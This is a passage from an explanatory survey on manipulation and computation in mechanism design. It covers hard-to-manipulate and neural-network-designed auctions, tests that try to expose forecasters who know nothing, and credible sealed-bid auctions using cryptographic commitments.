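A seller can make an auction truthful and fast by always selling everything as a single lot. In the example, bidder 1 wins the lot for 9, and the items produce a value of 10 instead of 18. If bidder 1 stays away, bidder 2 or bidder 3 gets both items and one is wasted. Nisan and Ronen found worse results when the auctioneer is buying, for instance when assembling a network route from privately owned links. If the problem is NP-hard, a fast truthful auction with VCG payments can choose a route that costs arbitrarily more than the best one.

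Using other payment formulas does not solve the problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, Dobzinski and Vondrák (2018) studied bidders for whom an extra item is worth less the more they already have. If bids were sure to be honest, a fast algorithm could secure at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total value. For some bidders of this type, no fast truthful auction without randomness can guarantee much more than 1/√m of that value, where m is the number of items. Ignoring constant factors, this is 10% for 100 items. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly even with random choices. Under a similar assumption, Dobzinski and Vondrák also proved that fast randomized auctions that are truthful on average cannot guarantee any constant share.

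### Submitting the lie as an appeal

The profit formula still holds when the auctioneer uses a shortcut, so a bidder gains from a lie only if it leads to a better division, measured by the bidder's true value and the others' bids. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism lets bidders suggest such improvements without misreporting. It has four steps:

1. The auctioneer publishes the allocation rule and a time limit.
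2. Each bidder submits a bid and an appeal, which is a small program that reads everyone's bids and proposes different ones to try.
3. The auctioneer runs the rule on the actual bids and on each appeal's proposal, compares the resulting divisions using the actual bids, and keeps the best.
4. Everyone pays according to the VCG formula.

In the example, bidder 1 bids 10 and submits the appeal "try the rule with my bid at zero". With the actual bids, the rule gives the pair to bidder 1, for a total of 10. With bidder 1's bid at zero, it gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for 18, so the auctioneer keeps that division. Bidder 1 pays 18 − 18 = 0 and avoids the loss. Bidders 2 and 3 pay 1 each, as they would if the auctioneer had solved the problem exactly. Nisan and Ronen also give a version in which the auctioneer always tries setting each bid to zero, so that no honest bidder can lose money.

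Appealing is safer for bidder 1 than lying. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 turn out to value their items at only 2 each. If bidder 1 lies by bidding zero, bidders 2 and 3 win, and bidder 1 misses the chance to buy the pair for 4 and gain 6. If bidder 1 appeals instead, the auctioneer compares a total of 10 with a total of 4 and gives bidder 1 the pair.

Some lie that nobody has thought of may still be better than honesty here, so honesty is not optimal in the usual sense. Nisan and Ronen instead call an action feasibly dominant if the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would have been better. They prove that an honest bid with a suitable appeal is feasibly dominant if the bidder has studied only the allocation rule, not the appeals that rivals might submit, and if the calculations behind the bidder's known lies fit within the time limit.

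Bidders with more computing power mostly help this mechanism, because they can submit any improvement they find as an appeal, and the items go to better uses. With no time limit, a bidder who can compute the best possible appeal does best by submitting it, whatever the others do. Bidders who can predict their rivals' appeals are a problem. A false bid might lead those appeals to a better division than an honest bid would, and the bidder's own appeal cannot reproduce this effect, because it changes only what the allocation rule receives. Nisan and Ronen extend their proof to bidders who have studied a limited number of rival appeals, but the time limit has to grow with that number. They did not know whether bidders would have such knowledge in practice, and nobody had tested the mechanism when they published it. Software that has taken part in many similar auctions might well learn what its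 rivals usually submit.

### Making the lie NP-hard to find

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, kept the ordinary shortcut auction and treated bidders' limited computing power as a potential "boon". They asked only that finding a profitable lie be NP-hard, even for a bidder who has seen all the other bids. Their theorem places two conditions on the allocation rule when each bidder wants a single bundle:

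- Greedy optimality: the rule never rejects a bid that fits alongside the ones it accepts, and never gives bidders items they did not ask for.
- Strong consumer sovereignty: no single bid is worth more than the whole division that the rule chooses.

An auctioneer can modify any rule to meet both conditions with little extra computation, by accepting leftover bids that fit and by switching to a single bid if it is worth more than everything accepted so far. The highest-bid-first rule already meets them.

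The proof starts from the NP-hard question of whether a set of bids allows a division worth at least K. With the example's bids of 10, 9 and 9, and K = 18, the highest-bid-first rule finds a division worth only 10. To turn the question into a manipulation problem, the proof adds a worthless token to each bid, so that bidder 1 wants A, B and token 1, bidder 2 wants A and token 2, and bidder 3 wants B and token 3. It then adds a fourth bidder, who wants A and B for 17.99.

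If bidder 4 is honest, they win the pair, pay 10 and gain 7.99. They can do better by bidding 11 for token 1 instead. This blocks bidder 1, so the rule accepts bidders 2 and 3, who get 18 between them. The others would have had 10 without bidder 4, so the formula gives a payment of 10 − 18 = −8. The auctioneer therefore pays them 8, a cent more than they gain by being honest. In general, to profit from lying, bidder 4 has to bid for the tokens of all the bids outside some division worth K. A profitable lie exists only if there is such a division, and anyone who finds the lie has found the division.

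Sanghvi and Parkes acknowledged that this is a worst-case result. A bidder with limited computing power cannot find a profitable lie every time one exists, but may find one often. The lie above, for example, takes a minute to work out by hand. Sanghvi and Parkes also had no proof that honesty is an equilibrium, and assumed that bidders who cannot find a profitable lie will bid truthfully. The voting experiments in the previous section give reason to doubt that NP-hardness alone would protect an auction of ordinary size from manipulation.

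Another difficulty is that manipulators and the auctioneer face the same problem of finding a good division of the goods. Bidders can profit by lying only if they find a better division than the auctioneer's rule does, so the protection depends on how good the bidders' software is compared with the auctioneer's. Better auctioneer software removes opportunities to profit by lying, and in the ideal case, the exact VCG mechanism, none remain.

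As Sanghvi and Parkes note, a successful lie in such an auction always improves the division, but it can leave the seller worse off. In the example with tokens, bidder 4's lie raises the total value by one cent, from 17.99 to 18. The seller would have received 10 and instead pays out 8, because bidders 2 and 3 now get their items free. When several bidders lie at once, the division may not improve, since each is responding to false bids.

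### Bidding under false names

Even the exact VCG mechanism is vulnerable to a bidder who can pose as several people. Suppose a bidder values A and B together at 9 and the only rival offers 10 for the pair. An honest bid loses, so the bidder registers under two names and bids 11 for A under one and 11 for B under the other. Both bids win. If either bid were removed, the other would still win its item, so neither reduces the value the others receive, and the bidder pays nothing for both items. Two separate bidders could do the same by colluding, but a bidder with two accounts doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that any auction that always finds the best division can be manipulated with false names.

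Sanghvi and Parkes showed that finding a profitable set of false names is NP-hard in general. In their construction, a bidder values a full set of 3q items at slightly more than q, and anything less at zero. A rival values any one or two items at 1, and any four or more at a very large amount. The rival values three items at 1 if they appear on a given list of triples, and at 2 otherwise. Each false name pays what its items would be worth to the rival. The bidder profits only by using q names that each buy a different triple from the list for 1, with no item in more than one triple. Deciding whether a list contains triples that cover every item exactly once is a standard NP-hard problem.

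The result requires the auctioneer to always find the best division of the goods, which is itself NP-hard. An auctioneer with enough computing power for that should expect some bidders to have it too. If the auctioneer uses a shortcut instead, false names become more powerful, because a bidder can use several names to steer the auction to a poor division, then use another name to correct it and collect a payment for the improvement. Sanghvi and Parkes left open whether a fast and reasonable auction could make false-name bidding hard.

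### Choosing a manipulable mechanism on purpose

In all these auctions, the designer would prefer a truthful mechanism but cannot compute it. Conitzer and Sandholm's 2004 example of the manager and the team, described in the opening section, supports the bolder claim that a manipulable mechanism can be better than the best truthful one. Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, gives the full theorem and relates it to the revelation principle. The proof of that principle uses a truthful mechanism that takes honest reports and plays each participant's best strategy for them. The mechanism therefore has to work out the lies that participants would otherwise have to find themselves.

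In the team example, Conitzer proves that the best truthful rule must give a manager with a real preference the team they ask for. To keep a manager with no real preference from being tempted to lie, the company must itself find a team without friends whenever one exists. The manipulable rule leaves that hard search to the manager.

Faster computers can help participants find profitable lies. Such a lie raises the total value when a bidder finds it in a shortcut auction, but lowers it from 2 to 1 when the manager finds it. The company still does no worse than under the best truthful rule, so it loses only the advantage it gained from the manager's computational limits. But the theorem excludes payments and random choices, and Conitzer left open whether it extends to mechanisms that use them. Since auctions depend on payments, the theorem does not show that a seller would gain from a manipulable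 auction.

### Auctions designed by neural networks

The auctions described so far aim for the highest total value, but many sellers want the highest revenue. Roger Myerson solved that problem for one item in 1981, assuming that bidders' values are independent. With two bidders and two items, the best truthful auction is still unknown in general. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to design such auctions. Their system, RegretNet, takes the bids as input and outputs each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item.

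Nothing in RegretNet's structure makes it truthful. Training instead pushes down a quantity called regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting when the others' bids are fixed:

regret = (profit from the best possible false bid) − (profit from the honest bid).

If the average regret over all possible values is zero, the auction is truthful. During training, a second program searches for each bidder's best false bid, and the network adjusts its rules to make that bid less profitable while keeping revenue high. Dütting and colleagues recovered essentially all the known optimal auctions for several items, with very small regret, and designed auctions for up to five bidders and ten items. For two bidders and three items, an older method based on linear programming took 69 hours, even with only five possible values per item, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in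 just over nine hours.

They also proved that low regret on enough training examples implies low regret on new ones. That theorem concerns true regret on the examples, though, and the search may underestimate it by missing the best lie. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, one bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports, far too many to try. The program instead starts from random false bids and repeatedly nudges each in the direction that raises profit, so it can stop at a mediocre lie.

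*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checked how much such searches miss by re-examining RegretNet and two later systems, ALGnet and RegretFormer. RegretNet's original search used 1,000 random starts with 2,000 steps each, while RegretFormer's used one start with 1,000 steps. The table gives the paper's results for three bidders and ten items, where each item is worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

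| System | Regret found by the original search | Regret found by the stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's bidders could gain about 70 times as much from lying as its own search had found, so the auction was not as close to truthful as it had appeared. Its revenue was about 11% higher than the others', but that figure assumes honest bids, so a seller could not count on it. In one auction with two bidders and two items, RegretFormer's regret was more than 400 times the original estimate. ALGnet's search missed even simple lies. It found a regret of 0.00156, but a bidder could gain 0.00217 on average by changing the bid on a single item.

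The stronger search first finds the best lie for each item separately, which takes thousands of trials instead of 10³⁰. It then uses those lies, alone and combined, as starting points for the usual nudging. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it found as much regret in 1.19 hours as a brute-force version of the old search found in 216.9 hours. If the 1.19 hours covers all 10,000 test cases, the stronger search took less than half a second per case. A bidder with a copy of the network and a good guess at the others' bids could run the same search before bidding.

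You et al. checked their method against an exhaustive search in small auctions and found almost identical results, but no such check is possible in large auctions. A search that isn't exhaustive can prove that a profitable lie exists but not that there is none, so even RegretNet's low figure reflects only the most profitable lies anyone has found.

### Designs that leave no lie to find

Other designers build truthfulness into the structure of the auction. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) uses a neural network to generate a menu of bundles and prices for each bidder. The menu may depend on the other bids but not on the bidder's own, which is used only to pick the entry most profitable for that bidder. A false bid therefore can't get the bidder a better entry. The second-price auction works the same way, since each bidder in effect sees a menu with one item, priced at the highest rival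 bid.

Two bidders may pick the same item from their separate menus. GemNet's training penalises such clashes but does not eliminate them. After training, an optimisation program goes through a grid of possible values and raises prices until each bidder prefers an entry that the auctioneer can supply. It adds a safety margin, based on how fast the network's output can change, to cover the values between grid points. A solution always exists because, at worst, the program can raise prices until the bidder buys nothing. In tests by Wang and colleagues with up to eight bidders and ten items, GemNet earned slightly less than RegretNet but more than earlier learned auctions that were exactly truthful. *MenuNet* (2026) applies the same principle to matching markets.

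In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) also searched for lies, but exhaustively. They studied the sale of one item to bidders whose values are related, where even approximating the best auction is NP-hard. An auction without random choices is truthful here if raising a winning bid never makes it lose, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Extending Myerson's method to related values often breaks the first condition. Guo and colleagues trained a very small network to imitate that method, then used an exact solver that either finds a case where raising a winning bid makes it lose or proves that there is none. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network on that counterexample or, as a last resort, raise the winner's price enough to fix the problem.

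On average, revenue fell 0.26% short of an upper bound that no truthful auction can reach. Revenue from the best alternative, a version of RegretNet that Guo and colleagues had made exactly truthful with the same tools, fell 2.7% short. The designer now does the hard computation instead of the bidder, and can do it before the auction and needs to succeed only once. However, the solver can handle only tiny networks, and the method covers sales of one item or of identical units to buyers who each want one. GemNet handles different items, but only for bidders who value each item separately or want just one. Neither method covers a buyer like bidder 1, who wants A and B only together.

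## Tests for forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster can misrepresent what they know by publishing probabilities on a subject they know nothing about. Proper scoring rules do not expose this, because a score means little unless the tester knows how predictable the events were. Someone who forecasts 50% every day gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, which is the best average anyone can expect for a fair coin but a poor result for rain in a desert. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) concludes that scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot show whether either knows the true probabilities.

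A pass/fail test is meant to distinguish forecasters who know the true probabilities from bluffers who know nothing. The tester sees a forecast each day and then the outcome, and gives a verdict after an agreed number of days. The test should nearly always pass someone who reports the true probabilities, which theorists call passing the truth, and it should give a bluffer some risk of failing. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test with a deadline can do both if the bluffer has unlimited computing power.

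### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast 30%, on about 70% of the days for which they forecast 70%, and so on. To measure this, take each forecast value p that the forecaster used and let r(p) be the share of those days on which it rained. Then add up, over all values of p,

(share of days with forecast p) × (r(p) − p)².

The forecaster is calibrated if this sum approaches zero in the long run. Philip Tetlock used calibration to assess political and economic pundits. Between 1985 and 2005, the optimists among them gave favorable scenarios a 65% probability, but those scenarios came true 15% of the time.

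Calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% before dry days and 90% before wet ones is not calibrated, although those forecasts are far more useful. An informed expert can also hide what they know by saying 50% on days when the true chance is 30% and on equally many days when it is 70%. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies how much an expert can gain from such strategic forecasts while passing a calibration test.

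The tester can also demand calibration on subsets of days, but a forecaster who misses a simple pattern may still pass. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on both odd and even days, although rain is certain after two dry days. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can simultaneously pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out, so adding checks does not solve the problem.

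### Calibrated without knowledge

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show how such a forecaster can pass a simpler test, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster counts rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes. The first forecast is 50%. After that, the forecast is 100% if the total is negative and 0% if it is positive, which keeps the total at ½ or −½ after each day. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

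Full calibration requires random choices. If the method were predictable, the weather might be wet exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and every forecast would look bad. Foster and Vohra's proof uses a game against an opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to be badly calibrated. Suppose the opponent had to announce a plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, which keeps the expected calibration score below about 1/k in a long game. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without hearing the plan by choosing among strategies at random in the right proportions.

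That proof does not give the forecaster a usable method, because with 11 possible forecasts and only ten days there are 11¹⁰²³ strategies to mix. But researchers have since found fast methods, and Hu and Shmaya note in *Expressible inspections* (2013) that a polynomial-time bluff exists for every calibration test in the literature. The difficulty of computing a bluff therefore does not protect calibration tests.

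### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni applied the same argument to every test with a deadline. Suppose a test passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the true probabilities are. If an opponent had to announce the process behind the weather, the forecaster could pass by reporting the announced probabilities. Choosing at random among several processes wouldn't help the opponent, since a random choice among processes is itself a process with its own probabilities. A version of the minimax theorem then implies that some randomised method passes with a probability of at least 99% on every sequence, without any knowledge of the weather.

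Keeping the test secret does not help either. Foster and Vohra point out that the bluffer can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. If each test in the mixture passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so does the mixture, and the theorem applies to it.

### The factoring test

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, asked how much computation a forecaster who knows nothing would need to bluff through a test. Their test requires the tester to have more computing time than the bluffer, so that the tester can simulate the bluffer's method and record, each day, the outcome to which the method gives the lower probability. Over 20 days, the method gives the resulting sequence a probability of less than one in a million. If that sequence occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it a probability below 1%. Otherwise, it passes everyone.

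Their factoring test needs no such advantage. The tester reads rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and checks whether the outcomes spell a number in binary followed by its prime factors, largest first. Take 8,051, which is 97 × 83. It has 13 binary digits and each factor has seven, so the message takes 27 days, leaving out the punctuation between the numbers. With a threshold of 1%, the test has three rules:

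1. If the outcomes do not spell a number followed by its prime factors, the forecaster passes.
2. If they do, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes on the last 14 days. The product is the probability that the forecaster gave to the factors after seeing the number.
3. The forecaster fails if the product is below 1%.

Someone who says 50% every day gives the factors a probability of 1 in 16,384 and fails if this message appears, while someone who gives each correct digit 72% just passes. The tester only has to multiply numbers and check that the factors are prime, which computers can do quickly even for very large numbers.

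A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails this test less than 1% of the time. Once the first 13 days have spelled a number, the forecaster can fail only if the number's factors follow. If the true probability of that continuation is at least 1%, an informed forecaster has reported that probability and passes. If it is lower, the forecaster fails only when the factors do follow, which happens less than 1% of the time. Let p(m) be the probability that the number m appears and q(m) the probability that its factors then follow. The chance of failing is the sum of p(m)q(m) over all m for which q(m) is below 1%, which is less than 1% because the p(m) add up to at most 1.

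A bluffer who passes on every sequence, by contrast, must be able to factor numbers. To factor 8,051 with the bluffer's method, someone could enter the 13 outcomes that encode 8,051 in binary and ask for the next day's forecast. They would then toss a coin weighted by that forecast, enter the result as that day's weather, and repeat until the coin had produced 14 digits. The method would pass the test if the factors appeared, so it must give them a combined probability of at least 1%, and each attempt has at least that chance of producing 97 and 83. Multiplication shows whether an attempt has succeeded, and the chance that 500 attempts all fail is below 1%. A method that makes random choices may occasionally fail the test, but this hardly changes the numbers.

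The same argument works for primes of several hundred digits. Fortnow and Vohra add that nature, as theorists call whatever generates the outcomes, could draw two large primes at random and output their product followed by the primes. A bluffer who passes the test on these outcomes can factor typical products of large primes, which would break many cryptosystems. The test therefore depends on the cryptographic assumption that factoring is hard, and it would no longer stop bluffers if an AI system or a quantum computer made factoring fast.

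Everyone passes the test on ordinary weather, because a sequence of wet and dry days almost never encodes a number and its factors. A forecaster in London who knows nothing could safely say 50% every day. Fortnow and Vohra show only that, if factoring is hard, no fast method lets such a forecaster pass on every sequence.

### Forecasts that prove theorems

Fortnow and Vohra's stronger test reads the outcomes as the record of an interactive proof. The record starts with a claim, followed by the prover's messages and the verifier's random challenges in turn. The forecaster fails only if all of the following are true:

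- The record would convince the verifier.
- The forecaster treated each challenge as nearly unpredictable.
- The forecaster gave the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n, where n measures the length of the claim.

An informed forecaster rarely fails. For all but a few challenges, only one set of messages can convince the verifier, and that set seldom appears if its true probability is at most 1/n. A bluffer who always passes must give convincing messages a probability above 1/n. Anyone could then draw messages from the bluffer's forecasts, as with the weighted coin, and after enough attempts convince a verifier of any true claim of this kind.

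Such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This class includes factoring and every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast bluffer who could always pass could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which computer scientists don't expect even quantum computers to do.

### When nature is easy to compute

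A theorem in *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) seems to contradict this. If nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, a polynomial-time bluffer can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability. A complete test is one that a forecaster who knows nature's distribution passes with high probability.

The factoring test runs in polynomial time, and so does a program that draws two large primes and prints their product, then the primes. If factoring is hard, this case must fall outside the theorem. The program can easily generate the sequence because it picks the primes first and keeps them hidden until it has printed the product, but a forecaster who sees only the product would have to factor it to predict the rest.

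The two results are compatible if "polynomial-time nature" means a program that calculates each day's probabilities from the public record alone. Such a program could not print the factors of a given product unless it could factor. The results are also compatible if a complete test only has to pass polynomial-time forecasters who know nature's program. The factoring test is not complete in that sense, because knowing that the program draws random primes does not help a forecaster find the ones it drew.

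Fortnow and Vohra's test for slower bluffers doesn't conflict with the theorem of Chung and colleagues either. The bluffer in the test has too little time to work out the outcomes, while the bluffer in the theorem may use more time than nature, as long as that time is polynomial.

The factoring test can catch a fast bluffer only when the public record determines what comes next but nobody can compute it in time. Encrypted data has this property, but there is no evidence that rainfall or inflation does. Where nature is easy to compute from the record, fast bluffs already exist in principle, and better machines only make them more practical.

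In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) propose accepting predictions if an auditor with limited computing power cannot tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated using those predictions. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no feasible calculation can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is wrong about each one, but it passes this test because no feasible check of the data can refute it.

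They prove that a program of moderate size can meet this standard, however complex reality is, when the auditor sees only its predictions for a sample of people. Meeting it can require far more computation if the auditor may also query the program about people outside the sample. An auditor with this access can therefore catch predictors that would pass if judged only on their track record.

### Demanding a whole theory

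Other ways around Sandroni's theorem do not rely on the bluffer's computational limits. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a whole theory before any data arrive, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. For 30 days of wet or dry weather, that means just over a billion forecasts, though the forecaster could instead submit a program that generates them.

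The test uses a fixed list of sequences, such as all those in which it eventually stops raining for good. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tester groups each listed sequence with all the sequences that start the same way. The shared start is long enough that the theory gives the i-th sequence's group a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i), so all the groups for that k together have a probability of at most 1/2^k. The theory fails if the actual outcomes belong to one of these groups for every k. If the theory is true, this has probability zero.

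A bluffer who picks a theory at random cannot avoid every such failure. The tester could form a group around each listed sequence that is small enough to lie inside the groups for nearly all the theories the bluffer might pick. Some outcomes fall into these smaller groups for every k, and the bluffer is certain to fail on those outcomes.

But those outcomes may never occur. For any finite list of processes, a bluffer can make failure unlikely under all of them. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) makes the related criticism that such guarantees do not give the odds of exposing a bluffer. The basic test also needs infinitely many outcomes. Another version fails bluffers after a finite time, but Foster and Vohra note that this time can be extremely long.

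A tester needs to see a forecaster's whole theory to catch a bluffer. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2008 that if a test uses only day-by-day forecasts and passes forecasters who know the truth, a bluffer can pass it too, even if the tester can wait as long as necessary before failing someone.

### Tests that a program can run

That result assumes that the bluffer can carry out any strategy, including one that no program could compute. Hu and Shmaya consider tests that a computer program can run, as a contract with a forecaster would require. They construct one that uses only day-by-day forecasts and that no bluffer relying on a program can be sure to pass, however long the program runs. The test can run in linear time. A bluffer who could determine whether any given program ever stops could pass every test of this kind, but no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

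Faster computers do not weaken this guarantee, and it does not depend on factoring being hard. However, it ensures only that each bluffer would fail under some computable process. The real process may not be one of these, and the guarantee sets no limit on how long a bluffer would take to fail.

### Restricting the theories

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how a bluffer can exploit the freedom to submit any theory. Suppose a benchmark gives each sequence of ten coin tosses a probability of 1 in 1,024, and forecasters pass if they gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. A bluffer can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability and spread the 1 in 1,024 over all the others. The bluffer then fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, so the chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024.

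Suppose instead everyone agrees that the chance of rain is the same every day and doesn't depend on past weather. The tester can then immediately reject any theory that says otherwise, and the forecaster has to name a single daily chance. The benchmark now averages the probability of the record over all daily chances from 0 to 100%. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, an expert who said 70% gave the record almost nine times the probability that the benchmark did. Any forecast from about 60% to 79% beats the benchmark, so a bluffer who names a random percentage passes about one time in five, and less often as the record grows.

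Pomatto proves that a set of theories allows reliable testing exactly when some average of them is far from every theory in the set. In the rain example, the average's forecast rises after wet days, so it is not a constant chance of rain and a bluffer cannot submit it. But the test also rejects an expert whose true theory lies outside the agreed set.

### Tests in practice

None of the tests described here that people use in practice resembles the factoring test. Calibration is commonly used, and a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with a fast algorithm, so Fortnow and Vohra's suggestion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms seems too optimistic.

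Many evaluations compare forecasters instead of passing or failing them. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) summarises results showing that a tester can identify the better informed of two forecasters. However, Olszewski and Sandroni showed in separate work that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can still pass a test designed to pick one who does.

AI forecasters also compete for rank. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's agent ranked first among 163 bots in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. A bluffer in such a contest needs a good source to copy more than computing power. *The copier line* describes ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes half of each round's 500 questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. Each of these questions comes with the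 source's own probability from ten days before forecasts are due, which an entrant who knows nothing could copy.

Developers often test a model on past questions so they don't have to wait for outcomes, but these questions can give away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of someone from 2035 asking whether alien life will be found before 2040. If the question already has an answer in 2035, that answer must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2040.

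*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) may describe the method closest to the factoring test. The method compares a model's answers to logically related questions. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, a tester can immediately see the mistake. Such questions could in principle be computationally hard. For example, a consistent forecaster asked for the probability that a long list of 3-SAT conditions all hold must answer zero whenever the conditions contradict one another. Checks on opposites are much easier to pass, since a bluffer can answer 50% every time.

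## Sealed-bid auctions with cryptographic commitments

Some auctions use a cryptographic assumption to keep the auctioneer honest, similar to the one the factoring test uses to catch forecasters who know nothing. Suppose two people bid 100 and 60 in a second-price auction. The winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who reads the bids can invent a third bid of 99 and charge that. Neither bidder can tell, because each knows only their own bid and the result. The proof that honest bidding is optimal assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules.

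In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, the auctioneer in a second-price auction can safely charge the winner a false price of 99, since another bidder might really have bid 99. An auction is credible if no safe departure raises the auctioneer's expected revenue. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly postal bidder his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids to suggest more demand than there is.

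### Google's advertising auctions

Google runs AdX, an exchange where websites sell advertising space, and also bids there on behalf of advertisers. Texas and other states alleged that a secret programme called Project Bernanke charged the winning advertiser the second-highest bid but paid the website based on the third-highest. With bids of 100, 60 and 40, the advertiser would pay 60 and the website would get 40, ignoring fees. Google allegedly pooled the difference and used it to raise advertisers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case* reports that a federal judge in New York counted the programme among the conduct supporting the states' monopolization claim. The judge decided only whether the allegations were plausible.

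The 2025 court findings concern other practices. In April, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled after a trial that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to sell ad space. In October, Judge Castel in New York held Google to her findings in related lawsuits (*In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable's list of the practices that Google can no longer contest there does not include Project Bernanke, but it does include two that also exploited Google's view of the bidding. "Last Look" let AdX see the best competing offer before it bid, and "dynamic revenue share" let Google adjust its commission from one auction to the next to win more of them.

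### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction designed to maximise revenue can be truthful, credible or static, but not all three. Static means that each bidder acts only once, without seeing what others have done. The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. Each pair of properties then belongs to one familiar format:

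| Format | Truthful | Credible | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending | Yes | Yes | No |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by overstating another bid. But bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

An ascending auction stays credible even if the auctioneer takes all the bids by telephone. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one of two bidders drops out at 60. The auctioneer could pretend the bidder is still in and ask the other for 61. But the auctioneer knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so there is a 1 in 40 chance they will quit. The expected revenue falls from 60 to 61 × 39/40, or about 59.5. If the remaining bidder had instead submitted a sealed bid of 100, the auctioneer would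 have known exactly how far to push the price.

These results depend on the seller having no private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller privately knows what the item costs them, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, although an ascending auction can still be credible.

The ascending auction can be too slow. Its number of rounds depends on the range of possible prices, and an advertising auction has to finish in milliseconds, before a web page loads. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, showed how to run an auction in two rounds by hiding the bids from the auctioneer until the auctioneer can no longer invent new ones.

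### A sealed envelope made of numbers

The auction uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment conceals a value until the sender opens it, a property called hiding, and stops the sender from changing the value, a property called binding.

The Pedersen scheme, which Ferreira and Weinberg suggest, works as follows with small numbers. The numbers 2 and 9 are public, and every result is the remainder after division by 23. To commit to a bid of 3, a bidder picks a secret random number, say 4, and publishes the remainder of 2³ × 9⁴, which is 2. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals the 3 and the 4, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

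Nobody can learn anything about the bid from the published 2, because every bid from 0 to 10 produces it with some random number. A bid of 8, for instance, produces it with the random number 3. Hiding is therefore perfect, even against unlimited computing power. To change the bid from 3 to 8, a cheat would need that matching random number, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows that 9 is the remainder of 2⁵. Binding therefore depends on the difficulty of finding this exponent, known as the discrete logarithm problem, which is trivial here but believed to be infeasible when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

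No commitment scheme can both keep a bid secret and stop the bidder from changing it if everyone has unlimited computing power. If several bids fit the published number, the bidder can find another one that fits. If only one bid fits, anyone who reads the number can find it.

### The deferred revelation auction

Ferreira and Weinberg's auction has four steps:

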